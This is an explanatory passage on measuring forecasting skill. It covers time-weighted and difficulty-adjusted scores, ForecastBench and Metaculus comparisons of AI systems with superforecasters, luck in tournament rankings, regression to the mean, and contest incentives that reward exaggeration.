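Item response models, which psychologists use mainly to measure people's abilities, add an estimate of how informative each question is. In the version that Schuler and colleagues use, the probability that a forecaster gives to what actually happens is, on average,

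1 / (1 + e^(−λ(θ − δ + τ)))

Here θ is the forecaster's skill, δ is the question's difficulty, and τ grows as more information becomes available. The number λ measures how much skill matters on that question. (Psychologists call λ "discrimination", but it describes the question, not how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.)

| Question | Average forecaster (θ = 0) | Strong forecaster (θ = 1) |
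|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (λ = 1, δ = 0) | 50% | 73% |
| Uninformative (λ = 0.2, δ = 0) | 50% | 55% |
| Hard (λ = 1, δ = 1) | 27% | 50% |
| Hard, but close to resolution (τ = 1) | 50% | 73% |

A good result on an informative question should count for more than the same result on an uninformative one. In a 2020 note, Schuler and colleagues therefore recommend item response models over simple scores for measuring skill.

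The model assumes that better forecasters tend to give a higher probability to what happens. That is true on average but often false on a single question. If an event with a 20% chance happens, somebody who wrongly said 50% scores better than somebody who correctly said 20%. Each question has only one outcome, so an estimated property of the question can easily be the result of luck.

Using the formula above as a score would also reward exaggeration, because estimated skill rises with the log odds a forecaster gives to the actual outcome. For an event with a 70% chance, those log odds average 0.34 for an honest forecast and 1.84 for a forecast of 99%. Item response models are therefore more useful for analysing a finished tournament than for prize rules announced in advance.

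### Accounting for when people forecast

An organiser can reduce the advantage of waiting by scoring every day that a question is open, including days before a person's first forecast. Three of the 22 studies did this by filling in the crowd's average score for each missing day. A stricter method scores a missing day as if the person had said 50%. Schuler and colleagues go further and give later days more weight:

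time-weighted Brier score = sum of wₜ(qₜ − x)² / sum of wₜ

Here qₜ is the forecast on day t, x is the outcome and wₜ is the weight for that day. In the linear version wₜ = t, so the second half of a 100-day question carries about 75% of the weight. The table applies each method to Anna and Ben's 100-day question, with a crowd that is 15 points off.

| Method | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.178 | 0.058 |
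| Crowd's score on missing days | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| 50% on missing days | 0.178 | 0.212 |
| 50% on missing days, linear weights | 0.152 | 0.181 |

All three corrections put Anna ahead, but filling in the crowd's score works poorly when the crowd forecasts well. If the crowd had always given the right probability, Ben would have scored 0.180, with no penalty for waiting 80 days.

The argument for weighting later days more heavily is that forecasting gets easier as information arrives, so a late error is stronger evidence of poor judgement than an early one. Somebody who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first. But decisions often have to be made early, and a judge who wants early warnings may prefer to give earlier days more weight. Schuler and colleagues reply that only skilled forecasters will repeatedly be right early.

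In simulated tournaments with 200 forecasters, ten questions and 90 days, scores that accounted for timing tracked the forecasters' true skill better than the ordinary Brier score did. However, the simulation assumed that better forecasters tend to start earlier, which favours any score that penalises delay.

Schuler and colleagues also analysed 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions in a four-year geopolitical tournament. Linear weighting gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules did, and they recommend it as the default. The better scores are weak evidence that linear weighting measures skill better, because they could also arise if superforecasters were more active. Earlier research had found that training in probability and working in teams improved accuracy, but under the new score they may not have helped. The choice of timing rule can therefore change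 the conclusions of an experiment as well as the ranking of individuals.

Daily averages can also reward dishonest forecasts when a question can resolve early, because dividing by the number of days it was actually open makes the weights depend on the outcome. Metaculus gives the example of a worker who sees a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. On its scale, where higher is better, honest forecasts would average +36, but forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would average +68. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the full scheduled period and scoring the days after an early resolution as zero. Honest forecasts then average +56, and the dishonest ones +48.

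### How ForecastBench compares people and AI systems

AI systems can answer every question on the day it opens, so effort and delay matter less for them. Comparing them is still hard because new systems appear every few months and expert human forecasts are expensive to collect. ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with each other and with superforecasters, even when they answered different questions.

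*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts a new round of questions every two weeks. Each round originally had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two simpler ones, but now has 500. Half of these are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, interest rates and counts of riots. Each can have up to eight forecast horizons, from a week to ten years. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The original design took equal numbers of questions from each source and spread them across subjects.

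Many market questions take months or years to resolve. The original design gave each forecast on an unresolved question a temporary score, the squared difference between the forecast and the latest crowd probability. When the question resolved, the real outcome replaced the crowd probability. The current leaderboard appears to count only resolved market questions, since *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reproduced the superforecasters' published market score from those alone.

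Raw Brier scores were enough while everyone answered the same questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the adjustment that replaced them in October 2025. For dataset questions, it uses the two-way model of forecasters and questions. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own error:

adjusted score = average of (forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price)

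This adjustment also removes much of the luck, as any question-by-question comparison does. In simulations by the institute that Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts. When the market's squared error was larger, the average forecaster's was larger by only about two thirds as much, so forecasters look better on questions where the market did badly. For the superforecasters' mix of questions, however, Dominus estimates that this effect changes the score by only 0.0006.

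### The parity finding

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and predicted parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity seems to have come early in that range. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked first among them and was the first to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On an early leaderboard with only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

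The institute tested each leading system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the hypothesis were true, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. These results don't prove equal accuracy, because a test can miss a real difference, but the institute says they fit parity better than AI superiority.

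The larger uncertainty comes from the human forecasts. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters took part on one day in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The systems they are compared with answered entirely different questions. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

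Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that these people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally forecast and update as a team. The result therefore doesn't cover teams that keep revising their forecasts, which might have done better. The reply also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest on record, are really dataset questions.

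### How much the market price contributes

On the main leaderboard, AI systems receive a recent market price with each market question, as the superforecasters did. Copying that price is an effective strategy. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus examined 527 entries in August 2026 and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored about 16 points higher on the Brier Index (the leaderboard's 0 to 100% scale) when they were given the market price. With the price they scored 68.1, but submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

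Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they received, but the test used a later price. Entrants received a price from ten days before the deadline, which had a Brier score of 0.084, while the test compared them with the price on the deadline, which scored 0.077. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because entrants on this leaderboard have tools. That is reasonable, since they can look up a newer price, but it makes the test harder than matching the price they were given. On the published index, 69 of 273 entries, about a quarter, scored higher than copying the older price would have.

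Two entries came closest to beating the market. Cassi's system was ahead by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus considers it fair to test these two without the correction because others had already singled them out. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited in 2024, than for Cassi, which drew attention partly because of the same results.

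These intervals also leave parity on market questions uncertain. Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.005, plus or minus roughly 0.024. The superforecasters could therefore be ahead by about 0.02, which was their overall lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

Leaderboards from different dates are also hard to compare. To turn adjusted scores into an index, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, which rose by 37% between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over that period, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score and marking on the leaderboard the score a copier would get. Dominus also notes that the institute had already disclosed the effects behind this critique.

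### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids these extrapolations by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots. It hides the humans' forecasts so bots cannot copy them, and chooses the bot team by its results on other questions. The table shows the bots' average lead, with negative numbers where the humans did better. The early results come from *AI forecasting in 2026* and the latest from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

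| Season | Bots' lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

This supports near-parity more directly than ForecastBench does, because both teams forecast the same outcomes. The spring result came from only 99 questions, close to the 93 of a year earlier, but its interval is less than half as wide, probably because the two teams' forecasts had moved closer together.

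The humans had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions they won. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The questions all resolve within months, so these results do not cover long-range forecasting.

### Testing on past events

Developers often test new systems on events that have already happened, because waiting even a few months is inconvenient. The test is fair only if the system has no information from after the supposed forecast date. Karger and colleagues warn that the published end date of a model's training data may be wrong, and that later stages of training can add newer facts. A system that searches the web can also find pages written after the event.

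Even a small leak matters. If a system with a Brier score of 0.20 finds the answers to 5% of the questions, its score improves to 0.19. It would take hundreds of questions to establish a real improvement in skill of that size. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat published claims that AI beats superforecasters in such tests as conclusive, because many of the papers report leaks. Paleka and colleagues say the ideal test is to ask about the future and wait for the answers.

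### Questions written automatically

If waiting is unavoidable, asking many questions at once yields more resolved questions from the same wait. Bosse and colleagues built a system in which AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, search the web and draft questions. Other agents reject drafts that are ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. The system produced 14,073 drafts from 2,500 starting texts and kept 1,499 questions, three times as many as the Good Judgment Project resolved in four seasons. All 1,499 were written within six days in autumn 2025 and were due to resolve by the end of the year.

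An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand. Three had to be annulled, which suggests an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. AI agents also resolved the questions, with an estimated error rate of 5%. Two of the 100 were recorded as "yes" instead of "no", or the reverse. Such errors hurt confident forecasters most. If 2% of answers are reversed at random, an event with a 1% chance appears to happen 3% of the time, and a forecaster who correctly says 1% looks overconfident.

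Bosse and colleagues also compared systems that were not available at the same time. They had AI agents research the questions in October and saved the notes so that models released later could forecast from them. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out near the end of the year, used notes that GPT-5 had gathered. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the same questions, so no difficulty adjustment was needed. But the notes did not all come from the same research model, which could account for part of the differences in score. The method is reliable only if a model's training data ends before the questions begin to resolve.

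Few of the questions were duplicates. Another AI model compared random pairs within the same topic and rated 70% as completely different and 2% as quite similar. But different questions can still depend on the same events. The set included 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, many of which a single ceasefire or its collapse could affect. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of 0.1 from one of these questions to another, the 121 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Across all 12 topics, a correlation of 0.02 within each topic would reduce the 1,499 questions to the equivalent of about 330 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.05 would reduce them to about 150.

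## Ranking many forecasters: why the winner is often not the best

The better of two forecasters will win unless they have unusually bad luck, but in a field of hundreds, somebody will have unusually good luck and often finish first. If 300 equally good forecasters had independent luck, the winner's luck would typically be about 2.9 standard deviations better than average. The winner would look exceptional, but a new set of questions would produce a different winner.

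Forecasters in a real field differ in skill, so the top score reflects both skill and luck. The share of each depends on how widely skill varies, especially near the top.

### A tournament that the best forecasters never win

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament of 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. On each question, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points reports a probability that is randomly either 10 points too high or too low, but never below 0% or above 100%. Everybody answers every question, and the lowest total Brier score wins.

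In contests between two people, the results are unsurprising.

| Typical error of the better forecaster | Typical error of the worse forecaster | Better one wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 73% |
| 0 points | 10 points | 87% |
| 5 points | 10 points | 77% |
| 10 points | 15 points | 78% |
| 10 points | 20 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 25 points | 76% |

Aldous then entered 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won. Aldous remarks that a result this strange might make one suspect a coding error.

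The best contestants all give almost the same forecasts, so they get almost the same score. Contestants whose forecasts are off by about 10 points score worse on average, but their forecasts differ from one another. With so many of them, a few will by luck have erred mostly towards the actual outcomes, and these can outscore the best contestants. Aldous compares this to shooting at a red target when the score depends on the distance to an invisible blue target nearby. The best shooters all hit close to the red target and score alike, while some of the less accurate ones hit near the blue target by luck.

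The size of the winner's error can be estimated in a simple case. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, so that a perfect forecaster scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who is off by e in a random direction on each question expects 0.25 + e². Over 100 questions, luck gives that average a standard deviation of e/10. To beat the perfect forecaster by a margin D, this person needs to be lucky by

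10(e + D/e) standard deviations

This is smallest when e = √D. With 300 contestants whose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 30 points, the winning margin D is typically about 0.016, so the most likely winner is off by about 13 points and ranks around 130th in accuracy.

A forecaster can rank well below the best, however, and still be accurate. The 100th most accurate contestant in Aldous's field is off by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.01 per question to the Brier score. The average addition across the whole field is nearly 0.03. Hiring the winner would usually get a much better forecaster than hiring at random, though rarely the best.

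The paradox also depends on some contestants being nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous shifted the range of errors to 5 to 35 points, then 10 to 40 and 15 to 45, the more accurate contestants soon became the most likely to win. Even then, the winners and the top ten finishers were less concentrated among the very best forecasters than one might guess.

Aldous doubts the model's assumptions that contestants have no general tendency to forecast too high or too low and that their errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same incomplete evidence, so most are likely to be wrong in the same direction on a given question. Shared errors move everyone's score together, so individual luck has less effect on the ranking. In a version of the model where half the contestants always forecast too high and half too low, a near-perfect forecaster was likely to win unless many more or fewer events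 happened than expected, in which case some of the biased contestants did better.

Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. It is hard to tell whether a real tournament meets that condition. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) mentions a way to make a rough estimate of the best scorers' typical error from the spread of scores, but the estimate depends on a model whose assumptions are hard to verify.

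### Evidence that good forecasters stay good

Reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two separate sets of questions. If luck decided most rankings, reliability would be close to 0, because people who did well on one set would do no better than others on the next. It would be 1 if everybody kept exactly the same relative score. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected several estimates of reliability.

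| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, random halves of each person's questions | 0.74 |
| Good Judgment Project, Brier rankings in successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, market earnings rankings in successive seasons | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, first season, two sets of questions | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, second season, two sets of questions | 0.54 |

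The first figure comes from 515 people who worked alone and updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. Each half contained about 21 questions per person. The market figures come from volunteers who traded on the project's prediction markets instead of stating probabilities. Their profits depended on when and how much they traded as well as on their judgement, which may be why their rankings were less stable.

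The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was a later IARPA tournament. The first-season correlation is based on 326 of its volunteers, and the second-season correlation on 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The first-season comparison used two sets of 94 questions but included anyone who had made five forecasts. Many people's scores may therefore have been based on only a few questions, which would lower the correlation.

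AI Impacts, citing the book *Superforecasting*, gives a higher correlation for the Good Judgment Project, 0.65 between performance in one year and the next. This estimate may be higher because of which forecasters were included or how their performance was measured. All of these estimates are above zero, so differences between forecasters persist to some degree.

In the Good Judgment Project data, the correlation between people's accuracy on random halves of the questions was 0.68 for their first forecasts on each question and 0.83 for their last. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that accuracy at the end depends on how much work people put into updating, and that some people consistently do more of this work than others.

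### Why both findings can be true

Even when scores correlate strongly across a whole field, results among the top forecasters can be nearly random. If the 300 contestants in Aldous's tournament each answered two separate sets of 100 questions, the correlation between their scores would be about 0.7, close to the figure for the Good Judgment Project. Among the 50 most accurate contestants, whose errors range only from 0 to 5 points, the correlation would be about 0.1.

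The high correlation comes mostly from the large gaps between good and bad forecasters, which luck can't easily reverse. Near the top, the differences in skill are so small that luck determines the order.

Real crowds do contain large gaps in accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports average scores for groups in the Good Judgment Project's second year. For forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life, superforecasters scored 0.095 and untrained people working alone scored 0.195 (converted to the 0 to 1 scale). Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the difference may not be due entirely to ability. Still, it is eight times the expected gap between forecasters who are typically off by 10 and 15 points. A season's results can therefore show who belongs in the top part of a crowd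 without showing who is the best.

### Predicting reliability from the number of questions

Adding questions makes scores more reliable, because luck averages out while skill stays. If people's true averages have a variance of V and luck on a single question has a variance of L, then

reliability with n questions = V / (V + L/n)

Anyone who knows the reliability r for one number of questions can work out what it would be with k times as many:

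new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to decide how long a test should be. Given a value of 0.74 with about 21.5 questions, the formula predicts 0.85 with 43 and 0.93 with 100.

The season-to-season rankings are far less reliable than that. The project asked more than 100 questions a season, yet its Brier rankings correlated at only about 0.4 from one season to the next. The table applies the formula to both starting points.

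| Reliability | Questions needed, based on random halves | Seasons needed, based on successive seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.57 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.74 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 0.87 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.93 | 100 | 20 |

The two columns differ partly because random halves cover the same months, when a person has the same job, interest in the tournament and sources of news. A year later, any of these may have changed. Volunteers also rarely answer every question in a season, and the two studies used different samples and measures.

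Splitting the questions into random halves can also make luck look like skill. If a ceasefire settles six related questions, about three of them will land in each half. Someone who guessed right about the ceasefire will do well in both halves, which raises the correlation between them even if the guess was lucky. The Spearman–Brown formula's predictions will be wrong too, because the formula assumes that luck is independent from one question to the next.

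Another assumption is that the new questions resemble the old ones and that forecasters' relative skill stays the same. The second column of seasons is only a rough guide, because a forecaster's results from ten years ago may be weak evidence of their skill now. A judge choosing people for next year should still give more weight to the season-to-season figures, because they measure what the judge wants to know.

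Neither column applies to the ranking among the top forecasters, whose skill varies less than that of the whole crowd. High reliability also doesn't prove that a score measures good judgement. If a scoring system favours people who wait for late news, those who always wait will score consistently well.

### What happens to the top 2%

The best scores are partly lucky, so top forecasters should expect to do worse next time, an effect called regression to the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% score on average 2.42 standard deviations better than the mean of the whole field. Multiplying this by the correlation between scores on the old and new questions gives their expected lead on the new ones.

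| Correlation | Average lead when selected | Expected lead next time | Share in the top 2% again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 2.42 | 1.79 | 36% |
| 0.65 | 2.42 | 1.57 | 27% |
| 0.40 | 2.42 | 0.97 | 12% |

Even with a correlation of 0.4, the group keeps a useful advantage. Its members are six times as likely as other forecasters to reach the top 2% the next time, though most of them don't.

The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters seem to have done much better than this. After the first year, with its 85 scored questions, the project put its 60 top performers into five elite teams. They outperformed all other groups by a wide margin on the second year's 114 questions, and Mellers and colleagues found "no evidence of Year 2 regression to the mean". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they defied regression to the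 mean two years in a row. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas a correlation of 0.65 would imply only 27%.

These results do not show that the original selection was free of luck, because the project gave the superforecasters talented and motivated teammates when it selected them. Other experiments in the project had found that teamwork improves accuracy, so the benefit of the new teams could have hidden regression to the mean. To separate the two effects, the project would have had to leave some top performers in their original conditions and follow them for another year.

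Mellers and colleagues conclude that forecasting is "at least somewhat skill based" and that the elite teams sped up learning. Aldous suggests that if luck played a larger part in selecting the superforecasters, their later success would be stronger evidence for the project's training methods.

### Moving scores towards the average

A judge can allow for regression to the mean by shrinking each forecaster's lead over the crowd:

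estimated lead = reliability × observed lead

If a forecaster beat the crowd by 0.08 on the Brier score and the reliability is 0.4, the best estimate of their future lead is about 0.03. Shrinking every forecaster's lead by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, but it gives a more realistic estimate of how well the winner will do in future.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when people have answered different numbers of questions, because shorter records need more of it. Suppose Anna beat the crowd by 0.10 on 10 questions and Ben beat it by 0.07 on 100. Their reliabilities based on random halves are 0.57 and 0.93. Multiplying each lead by its reliability gives estimated leads of 0.057 for Anna and 0.065 for Ben, so Ben now ranks first. The judge must adjust for question difficulty first, because shrinkage doesn't correct for it.

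Scores should also be shrunk towards the average of a suitable group. A new member of an experienced team is probably better than the average volunteer, so shrinking their score towards the average of all volunteers would move it too far. In Aldous's field, where nobody can be better than perfect, shrinking every score by the same proportion would be too crude for the people at the top.

### Testing hundreds of forecasters at once

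Under the usual significance test, a forecaster who is no better than the crowd has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. Among 300 such forecasters, seven or eight will pass on average, and a report that listed only those people would look like evidence of skill.

As with repeated checks over time, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 300 forecasters, a lead over the crowd must then exceed about 3.8 standard deviations instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false winner below 5%, but an 80% chance of detecting a real difference then requires about 2.7 times as many questions. Comparing every pair of forecasters takes 44,850 tests and requires about four times as many questions as a single test, so the 1,100 questions needed to distinguish typical errors of 15 and 10 points become more than 4,500.

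A judge who picks one forecaster to test before seeing the results doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because there is only one test. Aldous cites Hung and Fithian's work on verifying the ranks of winners, but warns that forecasters' scores depend on each other in a different way from the measurements in such studies.

When the evidence can't separate individual forecasters, publishing a range for each one's rank is more informative than publishing a single number. The following ranges should contain a forecaster's true rank about 90% of the time if skill and luck both follow normal distributions.

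| Place in a field of 300 | Range of true rank, reliability 0.74 | Range of true rank, reliability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1st to 15th | 1st to 90th |
| 30th | 8th to 120th | 5th to 200th |
| 150th | 60th to 240th | 30th to 270th |

With a reliability of 0.4, the person in 30th place could easily be a better forecaster than the winner. Ranks in the middle of the table contain almost no information about individual skill.

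An organiser can estimate a range for each forecaster's rank, without assuming normal distributions, by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the questions with replacement and ranking everybody again. Related questions should be drawn together. This method shows how unstable the ranking is, but it reuses the outcomes that favoured the winner, so the winner's range will still be somewhat too favourable.

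### Choosing a group

A judge who doesn't need a single winner can avoid much of this problem by selecting several people. Suppose the correlation between seasons is 0.4 and the judge picks from 300 forecasters.

| | Expected lead next season | Standard deviation of that lead | Chance of doing worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner | 1.15 | 0.92 | 11% |
| Average of the top ten | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.1% |

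The leads are measured in standard deviations of one person's score. Choosing ten people gives up some of the expected lead but almost removes the risk of ending up with a poor forecaster. The figures for the top ten assume that each person's luck next season will be independent of the others'. If they tend to share opinions, the risk falls by less.

The judge can also average the ten forecasts, which makes up for the lower expected lead. MacKay points out that the average forecast always scores at least as well as the average of the individual scores. If ten people are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average forecast is off by about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast is off by about 7.

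To measure the chosen group's skill, the judge has to score it on questions that weren't used to choose it, because scores on the original questions include the luck that helped people get selected. A tournament with 200 questions could use the first 100 to choose a group and the rest to measure it. The second score would be noisier than one based on all 200, but selection would not have inflated it.

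### Why a prize for first place distorts forecasts

So far the forecasters have been trying to be accurate, but a prize for the winner gives them a different aim. In the example where every event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who knows this and honestly answers 50% every time scores exactly 0.25 and has almost no chance of finishing first out of 300. If winning takes a score of 0.234 or lower, the best strategy is to move each forecast about 13 percentage points away from 50%, up or down at random. That gives a 0.6% chance of reaching the winning score, nearly twice the one-in-300 chance of winning if the prize were awarded at random.

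Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports more than 90%, they win whenever the event happens, so they think their chance of winning is 80%.

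Some contestants behave strategically. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, to predict American college basketball results. He modelled both the games and the forecasts that rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A leader has the opposite incentive, to copy the nearest rival so that luck affects both equally. MacKay did something close to this by accident in the 2010 World Cup tournament. To protect a lead with a few games left, MacKay switched to more cautious forecasts, which were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities that the runner-up had been submitting throughout. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first match. This stops people from reacting to the standings, but they can still exaggerate from the start, as in the example with 80% and 90%.

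Rankings can encourage other kinds of manipulation. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, observe that contestants have a reason to withhold useful information, because sharing it helps their rivals. If scores depend on how other people do, a contestant could also open fake accounts and submit bad forecasts from them to make their own look better.

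Removing financial rewards for accuracy does not solve the problem if forecasters still compete for status. The Good Judgment Project paid people who answered enough questions $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. But it also displayed the top 10% on leaderboards and made the top 2% superforecasters, so people who cared about those honours still had a reason to aim for an unusually good score.

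It is less clear how much exaggeration harms a crowd's combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages and can make use of honest reports. Exaggeration does more damage when the organiser wants to identify good forecasters, because the scores partly measure who gambled successfully.

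### Restoring honesty with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine who wins a contest, honesty cannot always be the uniquely best strategy. The contest has a finite number of possible results, but forecasters can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast have no effect on who wins. They propose using the scores to set each forecaster's chance of winning a lottery.

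With n contestants and one question, the Brier version is

chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

The chances always add up to 1. As with the peer score, contestants cannot affect the part of their chance that comes from other people, so an honest forecast gives them the highest expected chance of winning. In the example, the person who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of the prize from forecasting honestly and 48.5% from saying 100%. For several questions, the organiser averages each person's chances and holds one draw. This works however closely the questions are related and whatever the contestants' attitude to risk.

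The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In Aldous's field of 300, a perfect forecaster would have about a 0.34% chance of the prize, compared with 0.33% for an average contestant. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for one question and two forecasters, under mild technical conditions, no mechanism that makes honest reporting the best strategy can do better at selecting the more accurate forecaster.

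They therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This version can also rank all the contestants. As the number of questions grows, the chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%. However, the questions must be independent, and contestants must believe that information about one question is irrelevant to the others. Both versions need a score with upper and lower limits, so neither can use the log score.

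The second version also needs far more questions than an ordinary contest. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, and a perfect forecaster competes against one who is always 10 percentage points off. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster has the better Brier score 84% of the time. With the lotteries, the perfect forecaster has only a 50.5% chance of winning each draw, so reaching the same 84% takes about 10,000 questions.

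That is too much extra luck for a tournament with a few hundred questions. An organiser could instead follow MacKay's advice to make rewards proportional to scores, and choose a fairly large group for further work. The best forecasters would then have less reason to gamble, because honest forecasts will usually get them into the group. People who expect to fall just short would still gain from exaggerating.

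## Scoring forecasts against a crowd or market before the outcome is known

A judge who can't wait for outcomes can score each forecast by how close it is to the probability that a crowd or market gives. This proxy score is available as soon as enough people have answered. Luck affects it much less than it affects a score based on outcomes, but the proxy score penalises people who are right when the crowd is wrong.

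### Why closeness to a crowd can measure accuracy

Let q be a forecast, x the outcome and c a later consensus, such as the market price a few weeks after the forecast. The Brier score splits into three parts:

(q − x)² = (q − c)² + (c − x)² + 2(q − c)(c − x)

Suppose the consensus is calibrated and already reflects everything the forecaster knew. The difference c − x then averages zero for any given forecast and consensus, and so does the third part. The second part averages c(1 − c), which leaves

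expected Brier score = expected (q − c)² + expected c(1 − c)

The last term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so scoring people by their squared distance from c preserves their expected ranking and the expected gaps between their scores.

Scoring against a consensus also removes the luck in how events turn out after the consensus is recorded. Suppose again that events have a 50% chance, Anna says 50% and Ben is 10 points off. Anna's expected lead is 0.01 per question whether they are scored against the outcome or the consensus. The standard deviation of that lead is 2 × 0.1 × s, where s is the typical distance between 50% and the outcome or consensus used for scoring. An outcome is always 50 points away (s = 0.5), which is why it took 400 questions to cut Ben's chance of finishing ahead to about 2%. A consensus has usually moved much less than that from 50%, so Anna's lead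 varies less.

| Scored against | Typical distance from 50% | Standard deviation of the lead on one question | Questions needed to match 400 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later consensus | 5 points | 0.01 | 4 |
| Later consensus | 10 points | 0.02 | 16 |
| Later consensus | 20 points | 0.04 | 64 |
| Outcome | 50 points | 0.10 | 400 |

These figures assume that the consensus moves independently on each question. If one piece of news moves the consensus on many questions at once, the effective sample size is smaller, as it is when outcomes are correlated.

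### What happens when the crowd is wrong

Now suppose an event has a true probability of 80% and the crowd says 60%. Anna says 80% and Ben says 60%.

| | Anna | Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.16 | 0.20 | Anna leads by 0.04 |
| Squared distance from the crowd | 0.04 | 0 | Ben leads by 0.04 |

The proxy score puts Ben ahead by exactly the margin by which Anna is better.

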